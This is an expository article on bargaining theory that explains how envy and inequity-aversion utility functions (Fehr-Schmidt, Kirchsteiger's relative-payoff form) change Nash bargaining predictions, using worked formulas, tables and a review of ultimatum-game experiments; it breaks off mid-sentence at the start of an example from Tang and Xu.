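# Envy in bargaining: how minding a smaller share changes the predicted split

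## The bargaining problem and its standard answer

Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, predicts how two parties will divide a gain that neither can obtain without the other's consent. The standard version assumes that each party cares only about its own share. In economics, an envious party also feels worse off because it receives less than the other, in addition to having less money. Kirchsteiger's *The role of envy in ultimatum games* (1994) uses envy to explain why people in laboratory experiments turn money down, and Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* develops a more general model of people who care about equity. Both models keep most of the standard theory but change what the parties want, so this section begins with the standard prediction.

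### Two people and $100

Party 1 and party 2 can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. Otherwise, each gets a *fallback*, which may be nothing. The *surplus*, the amount that agreement adds, is $100 minus the two fallbacks. How much should each party expect to get?

For a long time, economists doubted that the bargaining problem had a definite answer. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), the usual view was that the outcome depended on a vague "bargaining ability", and even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, thought it depended on the players' psychology. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumed two highly rational people who were equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed of each other's tastes. He derived a single answer using only their preferences and what each would get without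 a deal.

*Utility* is a number assigned to each outcome to represent a person's preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The utility of a gamble is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a person's utility equals the dollars they receive, a coin toss between $0 and $100 is as good as a certain $50. The *feasible set* contains every pair of utilities that the two people can reach by agreement, including agreements to gamble. When both utilities are in dollars, this set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100), and its sloping edge represents the deals that use up the whole $100.

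The *Nash solution* is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' utility gains over their fallbacks. Write x for party 1's share and d₁ and d₂ for the fallbacks. With utility in dollars, the solution is the x that maximises

(x − d₁)(100 − x − d₂).

If both fallbacks are zero, the product is x(100 − x). Its slope is 100 − 2x, which reaches zero at x = 50, so the prediction is 50/50. If party 1 instead has a fallback of $40 and party 2's is still zero, the product becomes (x − 40)(100 − x), the slope is 140 − 2x, and the prediction is 70/30. Each party gets its fallback plus half of the $60 surplus. The same rule holds whenever utility is linear in money, and Nash stated it as each bargainer ending up with the same money profit.

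Moving one dollar from party 2 to party 1 raises the product of the two gains if it adds a larger percentage to party 1's gain than it takes from party 2's. In the example with the $40 fallback, a 60/40 split gives party 1 a gain of $20 and party 2 a gain of $40. Moving a dollar to party 1 would add 5% to the first gain and take 2.5% from the second, so the product would rise. The product is largest when both have gained $30.

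### The four axioms

Nash did not start from the product. He started from conditions that any sensible prediction ought to meet and showed that only the product rule meets them all. In the usual modern statement, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out, there are four:

1. Efficiency: no other feasible deal would make one party better off without hurting the other.
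2. Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both sides get the same utility.
3. Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one party's utility does not change the deal.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals become unavailable but the agreed one does not, the agreed one stands.

The proof starts with any feasible set. By scale invariance, we can choose the zero points and units of utility so that both parties' fallbacks are 0 and the product of their utilities is largest at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities adding up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery giving a small chance of that point and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1, so (1, 1) would not be the maximum. The set therefore fits inside a large square, symmetric between the parties, with one side along the line where the utilities sum to 2. Symmetry and efficiency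 make (1, 1) the solution for that square. The original set is smaller and still contains (1, 1), so by the independence axiom (1, 1) is its solution too.

The independence axiom is the most disputed. Suppose party 1's share is capped at $60. The Nash solution stays at 50/50 because that split is still available, even though party 1 can now get at most $60 and party 2 can still get $100. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky thought these maximums should matter, and in 1975 they characterised a rival rule that divides the gains in proportion to the most each party could get. Under the cap, with fallbacks of zero, their rule gives $37.50 to party 1 and $62.50 to party 2. Most work on envy nonetheless builds on Nash's rule or on explicit bargaining procedures that lead to it.

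### Unequal bargaining power

Symmetry is the axiom to give up if one party is simply the stronger bargainer. The *weighted Nash solution* maximises

(x − d₁)ʷ (100 − x − d₂)¹⁻ʷ,

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is party 1's bargaining power. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, credit John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with the idea and Kalai with a simpler derivation from the axioms that remain. Take fallbacks of zero and w = 0.7. At the maximum, 0.7/x must equal 0.3/(100 − x), which gives x = 70. In general, with utility in dollars, party 1 gets its fallback plus w times the surplus, and w = 1/2 brings back the ordinary Nash solution.

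This is the same 70/30 split that a $40 fallback produced with equal power. Somebody who sees only the split cannot tell whether the fallback or unequal power caused it, and envy will be a third possible cause. Because w can take any value, the weighted solution can also fit almost any division after the fact. It predicts something only if the value of w comes from a source other than the split it is meant to explain.

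### Why rescaling utility cannot matter

Scale invariance is not an extra assumption about bargaining, because utility numbers only represent preferences. If u represents a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. Nash therefore made this part of the definition of utility and did not list it among the numbered conditions on the solution.

If party 1's utility u becomes au + b, the fallback utility d becomes ad + b, and the gain becomes (au + b) − (ad + b) = a(u − d). The b cancels, and the a multiplies the whole product for every possible deal, so the same deal still maximizes it. In the $100 example, doubling party 1's utility turns x(100 − x) into 2x(100 − x), and the maximum stays at 50. The same holds for the weighted version, where the factor is aʷ instead of a.

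Kıbrıs illustrates this with the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff. Doubling the Union's payoff from every possible tariff leaves the agreed tariff at one half, because it changes only the units of utility, not anything observable. Changing the candidate country's payoff from t to the square root of t lowers the tariff to one third. The square root makes early gains worth much more than later ones, which is how the theory represents a dislike of risk. In the $100 example, a party 2 with square-root utility would get about $33 against a party 1 whose utility is still in dollars.

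While party 2 is behind, envy makes each extra dollar worth more to party 2, because the total is fixed and the dollar also narrows the gap by reducing party 1's share. If envy only multiplied the value of every dollar by a constant factor, that factor would drop out of the product and the predicted split would not change, however strong the envy. Envy moves the split only if it does something that a change of units cannot, such as raising the value of some dollars and not others, or shifting the value of a deal without shifting the value of the fallback by the same amount. Whether it does so depends on the exact form of the penalty and on who is ahead.

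### Two explicit procedures

Nash's approach doesn't specify who makes the first offer or what happens after a refusal. Experiments have to settle these details, and most use one of two procedures.

In the *ultimatum game*, the simplest of these, party 1 proposes a split of the $100 and party 2 accepts or refuses. If party 2 refuses, both get nothing. Reasoning backwards, party 1 sees that a self-interested party 2 does better by accepting any positive amount than by refusing it. Party 1 therefore offers the smallest positive amount, one cent, and keeps $99.99. (Kirchsteiger has party 1 demand everything, since party 2 then gets nothing either way and may as well accept.) Other outcomes are possible if we allow empty threats. Party 2 might threaten to refuse anything under $40, and a party 1 who believed this would offer $40. But a self-interested party 2 would not carry out the threat if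 offered $10. Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring each strategy to be the best one at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches, a condition called subgame perfection. The proposer's bargaining power in this game is w = 1.

Under *alternating offers*, a party that refuses a proposal makes the next one, but the gain loses value in the meantime. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that survives each refusal. The model goes back to Ingolf Ståhl and Ariel Rubinstein. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, gives a compact solution for bargaining with unlimited rounds. Let x be the fraction that a proposer gets. If party 2 refuses, it gets x one round later, which is worth δx now. Party 1, proposing first, must therefore leave party 2 δx, and keeps 1 − δx. So x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ) for the first mover and δ/(1 +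 δ) for the other. With δ = 0.9, the $100 splits into about 52.6 and 47.4; with δ = 0.5, it splits into about 66.7 and 33.3. Ray proves that no other outcome is subgame perfect by showing that the highest and lowest payoffs a proposer could get are equal.

A fixed last round changes this a good deal. If the game stops after two rounds and δ = 0.9, party 2 makes the final offer and can claim the whole gain, which has by then shrunk to $90. Party 1 therefore has to offer $90 at the outset and keeps only $10, despite moving first.

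The split also depends on how patient each party is. If the parties have discount factors δ₁ and δ₂, the first mover, party 1, gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) of the surplus. With δ₁ = 0.95 and δ₂ = 0.9, party 1 gets about $69, and if the two swap discount factors it gets about $34. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of moving first disappears, and Binmore and colleagues show that the split approaches a Nash solution weighted by the parties' relative patience. In that limit, a party that discounts the future at half the other's rate gets two thirds of the surplus. The weight w can therefore be derived from the parties' patience instead of being inferred from the split.

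The same model helps to decide what should count as a fallback. If a small risk that talks will collapse, rather than impatience, drives the parties to agree, the split approaches the ordinary Nash solution with the payoffs from a collapse as the fallbacks. Osborne (2018), in the lecture slides *ECO2030*, concludes that a payoff a party could get by leaving for another partner should not be used as a fallback. Such an option matters only if it beats what the party would get by staying. So if party 1's $40 arrives when talks break down, as in the running example, the prediction is 70/30. If it is an offer elsewhere that party 1 could take at any time, the prediction is 50/50, because 40 is less than 50. An offer of $60 elsewhere would raise party 1's share to exactly 60. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested both ways of treating an outside option, and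 the strategic prediction did well against the common practice of using any outside option as the fallback.

### The offers people refuse

The ultimatum prediction failed in its first experimental test. In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had people divide a few German marks, and some responders rejected positive offers, leaving themselves with nothing. Responders in later experiments also refused offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from these experiments and found that responders refused 16% of offers.

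Proposers also offered far more than a cent, but this is easier to reconcile with self-interest than the refusals are. A selfish proposer who expects low offers to be refused will offer a decent share, and Kirchsteiger points to experiments in which proposers gave considerably less when the other side could not refuse. In the groups described in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, nobody accepted an offer of zero, which is also consistent with self-interest because refusing zero costs nothing, while refusing $10 means giving up $10. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, add that a concern for the common good cannot explain such refusals either. People who cooperate at their own expense in other games may want to increase the total, but a refusal here destroys it. They also doubt that responders would make mistakes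 so often when the sums refused are substantial.

A responder who turns down $10 out of $100 would rather both parties get nothing than get $10 while the other gets $90. A utility function that depends only on the responder's own money, and rises with it, cannot represent this preference, but one that also falls as the other party gets further ahead can.

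## Choosing how to write the envy penalty

A utility function can represent the refusal of $10 out of $100 only if the penalty for being $80 behind is worth more than $10. Many formulas meet this condition but differ in how they treat a party that is ahead or only slightly behind. Refusals of low offers can't show which formula is right in those cases, because everyone who refuses a low offer is far behind. The choice still affects the predicted split, because the Nash solution depends on both parties' gains and one party is ahead in any unequal deal.

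In the formulas below, x is a party's own payoff and y is the other party's.

### The first models

Cooper and Kagel (2013), in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, trace the envy penalty to an alternating-offers experiment that Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth published in 1989. In that experiment, 81% of counteroffers would have given the participant making them less money than the offer they had just rejected. Ochs and Roth concluded that participants also disliked unequal divisions, and represented this dislike as a minimum percentage that a person will accept. In 1991 Gary Bolton expressed the idea as a utility function that rises with a party's own money and with the ratio of its payoff to the other party's. The ratio stops mattering once the two payoffs are equal.

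Kirchsteiger made no such exception for a party that is ahead. His simplest version, the *relative-payoff utility*, is

x − a·y,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. Every dollar that goes to the other party costs a dollars' worth of utility, whoever is ahead. Because a is below 1, an equal split is always better than nothing, so the two parties can always find a deal that suits both.

This function explains the odd counteroffers. Suppose a = 1/2 and party 2 is offered $30 out of $100. Accepting gives it a utility of 30 − 35 = −5. If it refuses, the gain shrinks to $60, and it then gets $25 while the other party gets $35, its utility is 25 − 17.5 = 7.5. Party 2 is better off with $5 less because the other party's share has fallen from $70 to $35.

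### Envy or fairness

At the time, many researchers explained such results by saying that people wanted a fair division. Kirchsteiger thought envy fitted the evidence better, partly because of the advantage of moving first. Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz had run a two-round game of alternating offers. When a tenth of the value remained after a refusal, a selfish proposer should have obtained 90%, but the demands that responders accepted averaged 69%. When nine tenths remained, the proposer should have obtained 10%, but accepted demands averaged 48%. Both results were closer to an equal split than predicted, but proposers gained 38 points in the second case and lost only 21 in the first. A wish for a fair division would not by itself explain this advantage. Güth and Tietz suggested that participants credited the proposer with a larger contribution, but Kirchsteiger found this implausible because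 the experimenters had assigned the roles at random.

Kirchsteiger's other main argument came from the *dictator game*, in which the responder cannot refuse. Robert Forsythe and colleagues reasoned that people who give only to be fair should give as much in this game as in the ultimatum game, but proposers give less. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran a dictator game in which even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what, most dictators acted selfishly. Kirchsteiger concluded that proposers in the ultimatum game make decent offers because they fear that an envious responder will refuse.

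With a constant a, Kirchsteiger's model predicts equally large departures from the selfish outcome in the two situations that Güth and Tietz studied, so there is no advantage to moving first. He therefore replaced a with a function e(x) that falls as a party's own income rises. He also thought this was plausible in itself, because people are more likely to refuse $1 out of $10 than $1 million out of $10 million. There is less money in the second round, so envy is stronger. The party that proposed in the first round would have to respond in the second, and its stronger envy there gives it the advantage.

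The dictator evidence supports only part of Kirchsteiger's case. According to Cooper and Kagel, the most common offer fell from an equal split in the ultimatum game to zero in the dictator game, which suggests that fear of refusal explains much of the generosity. But a dictator with the utility x − a·y would give nothing, and some dictators still gave half. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reports that dictators give about 20% on average across many experiments.

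Kirchsteiger also proposed a test. After accepting an offer, the responder would choose a number, with higher numbers giving the proposer more money and the responder less. An envious responder would always choose the lowest number. If responders chose higher numbers after better offers, their concern with relative payoffs would be about fairness. The *gift-exchange experiment*, which Ernst Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Arno Riedl reported in 1993, has much the same structure. A participant acting as an employer offers a wage, and another acting as a worker then chooses an effort level. Higher effort costs the worker money and benefits the employer. Workers respond to higher wages with more effort. By Kirchsteiger's criterion, then, envy alone doesn't explain how people respond to relative payoffs, although it may still be the main reason for refusals.

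### Separate penalties for being behind and ahead

In their 1999 model, Fehr and Schmidt gave each direction of inequality its own weight. For two people, the *Fehr-Schmidt utility* is

x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0).

The envy penalty is α for each dollar by which a party is behind, and the guilt penalty is β for each dollar by which it is ahead, so only one can be positive at a time. The payoffs compared are those at stake in the experiment, not wealth outside the laboratory. Fehr and Schmidt took the equal split as the reference point because participants arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and receive their roles at random.

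They assumed that β is no larger than α and is at least 0 but below 1. The first assumption means that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. It rests mainly on a 1989 study by George Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Max Bazerman, who asked people to rank outcomes for themselves and another person. For a given income of their own, participants strongly preferred equal outcomes to ones in which the other person earned more. Many also disliked earning more than the other person, but less strongly.

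Fehr and Schmidt keep β below 1 because at β = 1 a party that is ahead would be willing to throw money away just to reduce its lead, which they found very implausible. Throwing away a dollar narrows the gap by one dollar. Giving that dollar to the other party narrows the gap by two, so a party that is ahead is indifferent between keeping the dollar and giving it away at β = 0.5.

No similar argument limits α. If a party that is behind gives up a dollar, it loses the dollar and falls a dollar further behind, for a total loss of 1 + α. Reducing the other party's share by D dollars is worth α·D to it, so the sacrifice is worthwhile if D is at least (1 + α)/α. At α = 1, the party will give up a dollar to reduce the other's share by $2, and at α = 4 a reduction of $1.25 is enough. Fehr and Schmidt thought behaviour in experiments suggested that some people have values as high as 4.

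The *minimum acceptable share* is the share at which a party is indifferent between the deal and no deal. If s is the responder's fraction of the total and is below one half, the responder's utility is s − α(1 − 2s). Setting this to zero gives

s = α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 1/3 the responder refuses any offer below 20%, and with α = 0.75 any offer below 30%. The threshold rises with α but always stays below 50%.

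The simplest version sets β to zero, so a party minds being behind but doesn't care how far ahead it is. *Envy can promote more equal division in alternating-offer bargaining* (Kohler, 2012) uses this envy-only version. It has one parameter per person and is enough to explain refusals, because accepting a low offer would always leave the responder behind.

### Is being ahead pleasant?

For a party that is behind, the Fehr-Schmidt and relative-payoff functions represent the same preferences, so no experiment on refusals of low offers could distinguish between them. When y is larger than x, the Fehr-Schmidt utility is (1 + α)x − α·y. Dividing by 1 + α, which only changes the units, gives x − a·y with a = α/(1 + α). Every α above zero corresponds to some a between 0 and 1, and α = 1 corresponds to a = 1/2.

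The forms of the penalty differ once the party has the larger share. The table shows the utilities of three splits of $100. The last row uses a smooth penalty on the squared distance from a fair share, here $50. I chose the parameters so that the party would refuse $30 in every row except the first.

| Utility function | Parameters | 70/30 | 50/50 | 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own money only | none | 70 | 50 | 30 |
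| Envy only | α = 1, β = 0 | 70 | 50 | −10 |
| Fehr-Schmidt | α = 1, β = 0.25 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Relative-payoff | a = 1/2 | 55 | 25 | −5 |
| Squared distance, x − k(x − 50)² | k = 0.1 | 30 | 50 | −10 |

Doubling the relative-payoff row gives 110, 50 and −10 and leaves the preferences unchanged. The result matches the envy-only row except at 70/30, where the party values its $40 lead as much as another $40 in cash. The relative-payoff function is the Fehr-Schmidt formula with β = −α, so being ahead by some amount is as pleasant as being behind by that amount is unpleasant.

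Fehr and Schmidt believed that some people enjoy being ahead, and they ruled out negative values of β only because such people would have almost no effect on the outcomes of the games they studied. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer who knows the responder's minimum acceptable share will offer exactly that, whether β is zero or negative. This reason doesn't apply to the Nash solution, where the leading party's utility from each extra dollar directly affects the split.

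The evidence on choices made by people who are ahead mostly goes against the relative-payoff function. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes experiments by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in which participants chose between divisions of money. Preferences for being ahead, whatever the other party's position, were consistent with 60% of the choices, compared with 68% for self-interest, 75% for a dislike of inequality in both directions, and 97% for preferences that put a positive weight on both people's payoffs. The last of these, however, cannot explain why anyone would refuse money in the ultimatum game. Fehr and Charness conclude that neither pure envy nor pure altruism can account for both the refusals and the gifts.

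In 1998 David Levine raised a further difficulty with making utility linear in both payoffs. Under that assumption, he used refusals in ultimatum experiments to estimate how strongly people dislike the other party's gains. Proposers and responders come from the same population, so the estimates also imply what proposers should offer, but actual offers were substantially lower.

### Kinked and smooth penalties

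The Fehr-Schmidt function has a kink at the equal split, and the first dollar of inequality lowers utility as much as the fiftieth. In *ERC*, Bolton and Ockenfels (2000) proposed a model in which people care about their own payoff and their relative standing, but left the exact formula open. Utility rises with a party's own money. For a given amount of money, it is highest when the party's share of the total equals the average share (one half for two people), and it falls off smoothly on either side.

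Because the curve is flat at its peak, a tiny departure from equality is barely penalised. A dictator with these preferences would therefore always keep at least slightly more than half, as Fehr and Schmidt objected, yet many dictators give exactly half. The kink in the linear penalty can explain this, but only for people with β above 0.5, who would rather give the other person a dollar than keep it. Julio Rotemberg considers that much altruism implausible. The linear penalty also has trouble explaining gifts between zero and half, because a Fehr-Schmidt dictator gives either nothing or half unless β is exactly 0.5. James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim offer another explanation for the equal splits: these dictators want to appear fair. If so, no function of the two payoffs alone would capture their behaviour.

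A common smooth formula is the quadratic one in the last row of the table,

x − k(x − s)²,

where s is now the party's fair share in dollars and k is the strength of the penalty. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues used a version of it in 2007 to study what people consider fair when they have produced the money themselves, and there s need not be half. The formula is convenient because it has no kink, but it ties envy and guilt together. A party with s = 50 refuses $30 out of $100 if k is above 0.075. It prefers 50/50 to 70/30 if k is above 0.05. Anyone envious enough to refuse $30 would therefore also turn down a $20 gain to avoid being ahead, which few people would expect of a typical responder.

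To represent envy, s has to be a share of what the parties actually receive, so that it falls to zero when they get nothing. If s stayed at $50 after a refusal, getting nothing would have a utility of −250 in the example, and the party would accept any offer. For this case, Ockenfels and Bolton's model treats a total of zero as an equal split.

The Fehr-Schmidt function also gives the same minimum acceptable percentage for $10 as for $10,000. The quadratic formula with a fixed k predicts more refusals at larger stakes, because the penalty grows with the square of the amount. At k = 0.1, a party offered 30% would accept $3 out of $10 but refuse $30 out of $100. The evidence suggests that people refuse less often as stakes rise. In an experiment that Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth ran in the Slovak Republic, responders refused 26% of offers below half at the smallest stakes and 14% at the largest,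 about three months' wages. Steffen Andersen and colleagues raised the stakes a thousandfold, and at the highest level responders refused only one of 24 offers, even though most proposers offered less than 20%. Ockenfels and Bolton's model and Kirchsteiger's fading envy both predict this decline in refusals. For ordinary amounts, the Fehr-Schmidt function is a reasonable approximation.

### Spite, envy-freeness and loss aversion

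Envy is easy to confuse with spite. An envious person minds the other party's money only when the other has more, while a spiteful person likes to see the other party lose money even when the other is already behind. By this definition, Kirchsteiger's "envy" includes spite, and Capraro and colleagues call people whose utility falls with the other's payoff in this way "spiteful".

In the theory of fair division, a division is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. Each person judges all the bundles by their own tastes, without comparing their well-being with anyone else's. Suppose two heirs divide a piano and a car. If the pianist gets the piano and the driver gets the car, neither wants to swap, so the division is envy-free even if the car is worth three times as much. A Fehr-Schmidt party who looked at the market values would still mind the difference. When the only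 thing to divide is money, everyone prefers the larger pile, so only an equal split is envy-free. Kohler cites experiments by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe in which these comparisons of bundles played a limited role and a dislike of unequal outcomes mattered more.

Envy also has a close formal relationship to *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Whether something counts as a loss depends on a reference point. Kohler points out that if the reference point is an equal split, the envy-only function is a loss-averse one. In the $100 example, y is 100 − x, so a party that is behind has the utility

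x − α(100 − 2x) = x − 2α(50 − x).

The right-hand side describes someone who loses an extra 2α for each dollar below $50. The factor is 2 because moving a dollar from one party to the other changes the gap by two dollars. Fehr and Schmidt likewise describe their assumption that α is at least as large as β as loss aversion in social comparisons.

What sets the reference point matters more than what the penalty is called, because the two interpretations give the same utilities only while the total stays fixed. If a refusal shrinks the gain to $60 and the parties then split it equally, an envious party has nothing to envy, while someone who still expects $50 is $20 short. The reference point can also move during bargaining, as in Bram Driesen, Andrés Perea and Hans Peters's model, where it is the highest share that the opponent has turned down so far. In their model, greater loss aversion leads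 to a smaller share, whereas in Kohler's model greater envy leads to a larger one.

### More than two people

With n people, Fehr and Schmidt add up the gaps between a person and each of the others and divide by n − 1:

xᵢ − [α/(n − 1)]·Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [β/(n − 1)]·Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

Here xᵢ is the person's own payoff, and the sums run over everyone else. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the importance of inequality from growing with group size. The relative-payoff function needs a similar correction. If it subtracted a times the sum of the others' payoffs, then with three people and a = 1/2, an equal split would be worth zero.

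Ockenfels and Bolton's model compares a person only with the group average. Suppose someone gets $30 out of $100 and the other two get either $35 each or $10 and $60. The person's share is 30% in both cases, so the model assigns both the same utility. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the Fehr-Schmidt utility is 25 in the first case and 12.5 in the second. Fehr and Schmidt argued that the average is the wrong comparison in experiments where members of a group can pay to punish those who contribute nothing. A contributor with a below-average share could raise it just as much by punishing another contributor, so the model cannot explain why contributors single out the person who contributed nothing.

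Experiments with three people have raised problems for both models. Werner Güth and Eric van Damme had one person propose a division among three, which one of the others could refuse on behalf of everyone. Proposers gave the powerless third person very little, and responders did not seem to mind. Responders accepted every offer of around 40% to themselves, whereas responders in two-person games refuse about a fifth of such offers. Bolton and Ockenfels took this as support for their model, because 40% is more than an equal share among three people.

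John Kagel and Katherine Wolfe then designed a harder test with $15 to divide. If the responder refused, the third person received a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12. With any positive prize, a responder who refuses gets nothing while someone else gets money, so in Ockenfels and Bolton's model the responder should accept every positive offer. The Fehr-Schmidt function allows some refusals when the prize is small, but almost none at $12, because refusing leaves the responder $12 behind the third person. Responders refused 20% of offers when the prize was $12 and 21% when it was zero. They seem to have compared themselves with the proposer and ignored the third person. Fehr and Schmidt had allowed for this, writing that whom people compare themselves with is ultimately an empirical question.

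## The Nash split when the two sides are equally placed

Suppose two people with equal bargaining power are dividing $100, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. Party 1 is envious and party 2 is not. Even though party 1 will refuse low offers that party 2 would accept, it gets exactly half under Fehr-Schmidt utility, however envious it is. Under relative-payoff utility, it gets more than half. Party 1 can refuse exactly the same offers under both functions, so the difference in its share comes entirely from the utility each function assigns to being ahead.

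### Envy as a fallback

Let x be party 1's share as a fraction of the total, and leave guilt aside. If x is below one half, party 2's lead is 1 − 2x, and party 1's Fehr-Schmidt utility is

x − α(1 − 2x) = (1 + 2α)x − α.

*Compromise by "multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) uses this form for a party that is behind. It is party 1's own share multiplied by one constant, minus another. This rescaling does not change the Nash solution if it also applies to the outcome without a deal.

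Here it doesn't. If a refusal handed the whole $100 to party 2, party 1's utility after refusing would be −α. Its gain from a deal would be (1 + 2α)x, the constant factor would drop out of the Nash product, and envy would have no effect at all. But a refusal leaves both parties with nothing. Nobody is behind, so party 1's utility is zero, and the −α stays in the gain:

(1 + 2α)x − α = (1 + 2α)(x − m), where m = α/(1 + 2α).

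The number m is the minimum acceptable share. The factor 1 + 2α still drops out, leaving x − m, the gain of a self-interested party with a fallback of m. So while party 1 is behind, its envy has the same effect on the Nash product as a better fallback. The equivalent fallback is $16.67 when α = 0.25, $33.33 when α = 1, and $44.44 when α = 4, a value Fehr and Schmidt thought some people have.

### Why Fehr-Schmidt envy leaves the split at 50/50

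A real fallback of $33.33 would raise party 1's share to $66.67. Envy can't raise it above $50, because envy works like a fallback only while party 1 is behind. One can find the split by assuming that one party is behind, replacing its envy with the equivalent fallback, and checking whether that party is still behind in the resulting split.

Suppose party 1 has α = 1 and party 2 has α = 0.25. If party 1 is behind, its equivalent fallback is $33.33, and party 2, being ahead, has none. With equal power, each gets half of the remaining $66.67, so party 1 ends up with $66.67, which contradicts the assumption that it is behind. If party 2 is behind instead, its equivalent fallback is $16.67, and half of the remaining $83.33 brings it to $58.33, which is also a contradiction. Neither party can be behind, so the split is 50/50.

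For any other values of α, the calculation also gives the party assumed to be behind a share of ½(1 + m), which is at least one half. The Nash product therefore rises as party 1's share climbs towards $50 and falls once it passes $50.

At 50/50 there is no inequality, so each party's gain is 50. Moving a dollar from party 2 to party 1 raises party 1's gain by 2%. Party 2 loses the dollar and also falls $2 behind, and together these lower its utility by 1.5 units, or 3% of its gain. Moving a dollar the other way raises party 2's gain by 2% and lowers party 1's by 6%. Both moves lower the product of the gains, and more envy would lower it further. Guilt below one half strengthens the result, because it makes the extra dollar worth less to the party that gets the larger share.

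The same result can be seen on a graph with party 1's utility on the horizontal axis and party 2's on the vertical axis. For self-interested parties, the deals that use up the whole $100 form a straight frontier from (0, 100) to (100, 0), with a slope of −1. Envy bends this frontier inwards on both sides of the equal split. In the example, it starts at (0, 66.7), where party 1 is just willing to accept, runs to (50, 50) with a slope of −1/3, and then drops to (83.3, 0) with a slope of −1.5. This creates an outward-pointing corner at (50, 50). The curve along which the Nash product equals 2,500 has a slope of −1 at that point, which lies between the two slopes, so the curve touches the frontier only at the corner. Increasing either party's envy tilts one of the two segments further inwards but leaves the corner where it is.

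Echenique and Núñez reach 50/50 with a different rule. They measure how good a deal is for a party by the fraction of all possible divisions, including wasteful ones, that the party likes no better than that deal. They then choose the deal that makes the smaller of the two parties' fractions as large as possible. If both parties have the same level of guilt and it is below one half, this rule gives an equal split whatever their envy. They also show that envy doesn't change which deals are efficient. The parties could always share a wasted dollar equally, which would benefit both without widening the gap, and a party that is behind always prefers a larger share.

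Envy does change the split under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which takes account of the most each party could get. That maximum is limited by what the other side would refuse. In the example, party 1 could get at most $83.33 and party 2 at most $66.67, so the rule gives party 1, the more envious party, about $54 instead of $50. The 50/50 result therefore depends partly on Nash's independence axiom.

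### When being ahead is pleasant

Party 1's relative-payoff utility can be rewritten in the same way:

x − a(1 − x) = (1 + a)(x − a/(1 + a)).

The minimum acceptable share is now a/(1 + a). This equals α/(1 + 2α) when a = α/(1 + α), the value at which the two functions agree about a party that is behind. But the relative-payoff formula doesn't change when party 1 takes the lead, so its envy is equivalent to the same fallback at every split. Writing b for party 2's envy, each party gets its minimum acceptable share plus half of what remains, and party 1's share is

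x = ½[1 + a/(1 + a) − b/(1 + b)].

If a = 0 and b = 0.5, party 2 will not accept less than a third. It gets that third plus half of the remaining two thirds, or two thirds in total. Party 1, which cares only about money, gets one third.

The table compares the Nash products for several splits of the $100. The values of a and b match those of α, so each party refuses the same offers under both functions.

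| Party 1 / party 2 | Own money only | Fehr-Schmidt (α = 1 and 0.25) | Relative-payoff (a = 0.5, b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/60 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 520 |
| 45/55 | 2,475 | 1,925 | 805 |
| 50/50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 55/45 | 2,475 | 2,338 | 1,105 |
| 60/40 | 2,400 | 2,100 | 1,120 |
| 65/35 | 2,275 | 1,788 | 1,045 |

The Fehr-Schmidt product is largest at 50/50, and the relative-payoff product is largest at about 58/42 in party 1's favor. At the equal split, party 1's relative-payoff utility is only 25, because party 2's $50 lowers it even though party 1 is not behind. Moving a dollar from party 2 to party 1 raises party 1's gain by 1.5 units, or 6%, and lowers party 2's gain of 40 by 3%, so the product rises. It keeps rising until the split reaches about 58/42.

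When the parties are equally placed, the form of the penalty determines whether envy changes the split. Knowing exactly which offers each party would refuse is not enough to predict the Nash split, which also depends on how each party feels about being ahead. For example, if one party has α = 4 and the other has no envy, the envious party gets 50% under Fehr-Schmidt utility and 72% under relative-payoff utility.

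Bolle and Otto's *Role-dependent Social Preferences* uses the relative-payoff function to argue that spiteful players get more than self-interested ones under Nash bargaining, and describes the argument for inequity aversion as similar. The similarity holds for the minimum acceptable share, since both spiteful and inequity-averse players refuse very unfavourable deals, but inequity aversion gains a player nothing when the two sides are equally placed.

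Bolle and Otto add that such preferences protect a player only if the other side knows about them. Under relative-payoff utility, this gives a self-interested party a reason to pretend to be envious. If party 2 can convince party 1 that b is 0.5 when it is really zero, its share rises from $50 to $66.67. Under Fehr-Schmidt utility, the same pretence would not increase an equally placed party's share.

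### Tang and Xu's example

Tang and Xu (2025), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games with δ-Rationality*, work through the $100 problem with preferences of the relative-payoff kind. They model each party's payoff as a weighted average of its own money and the difference between its money and the other party's. The weight on its own money is δ, which they call the party's degree of rationality and which has nothing to do with the discount factor. For party 1 the payoff is

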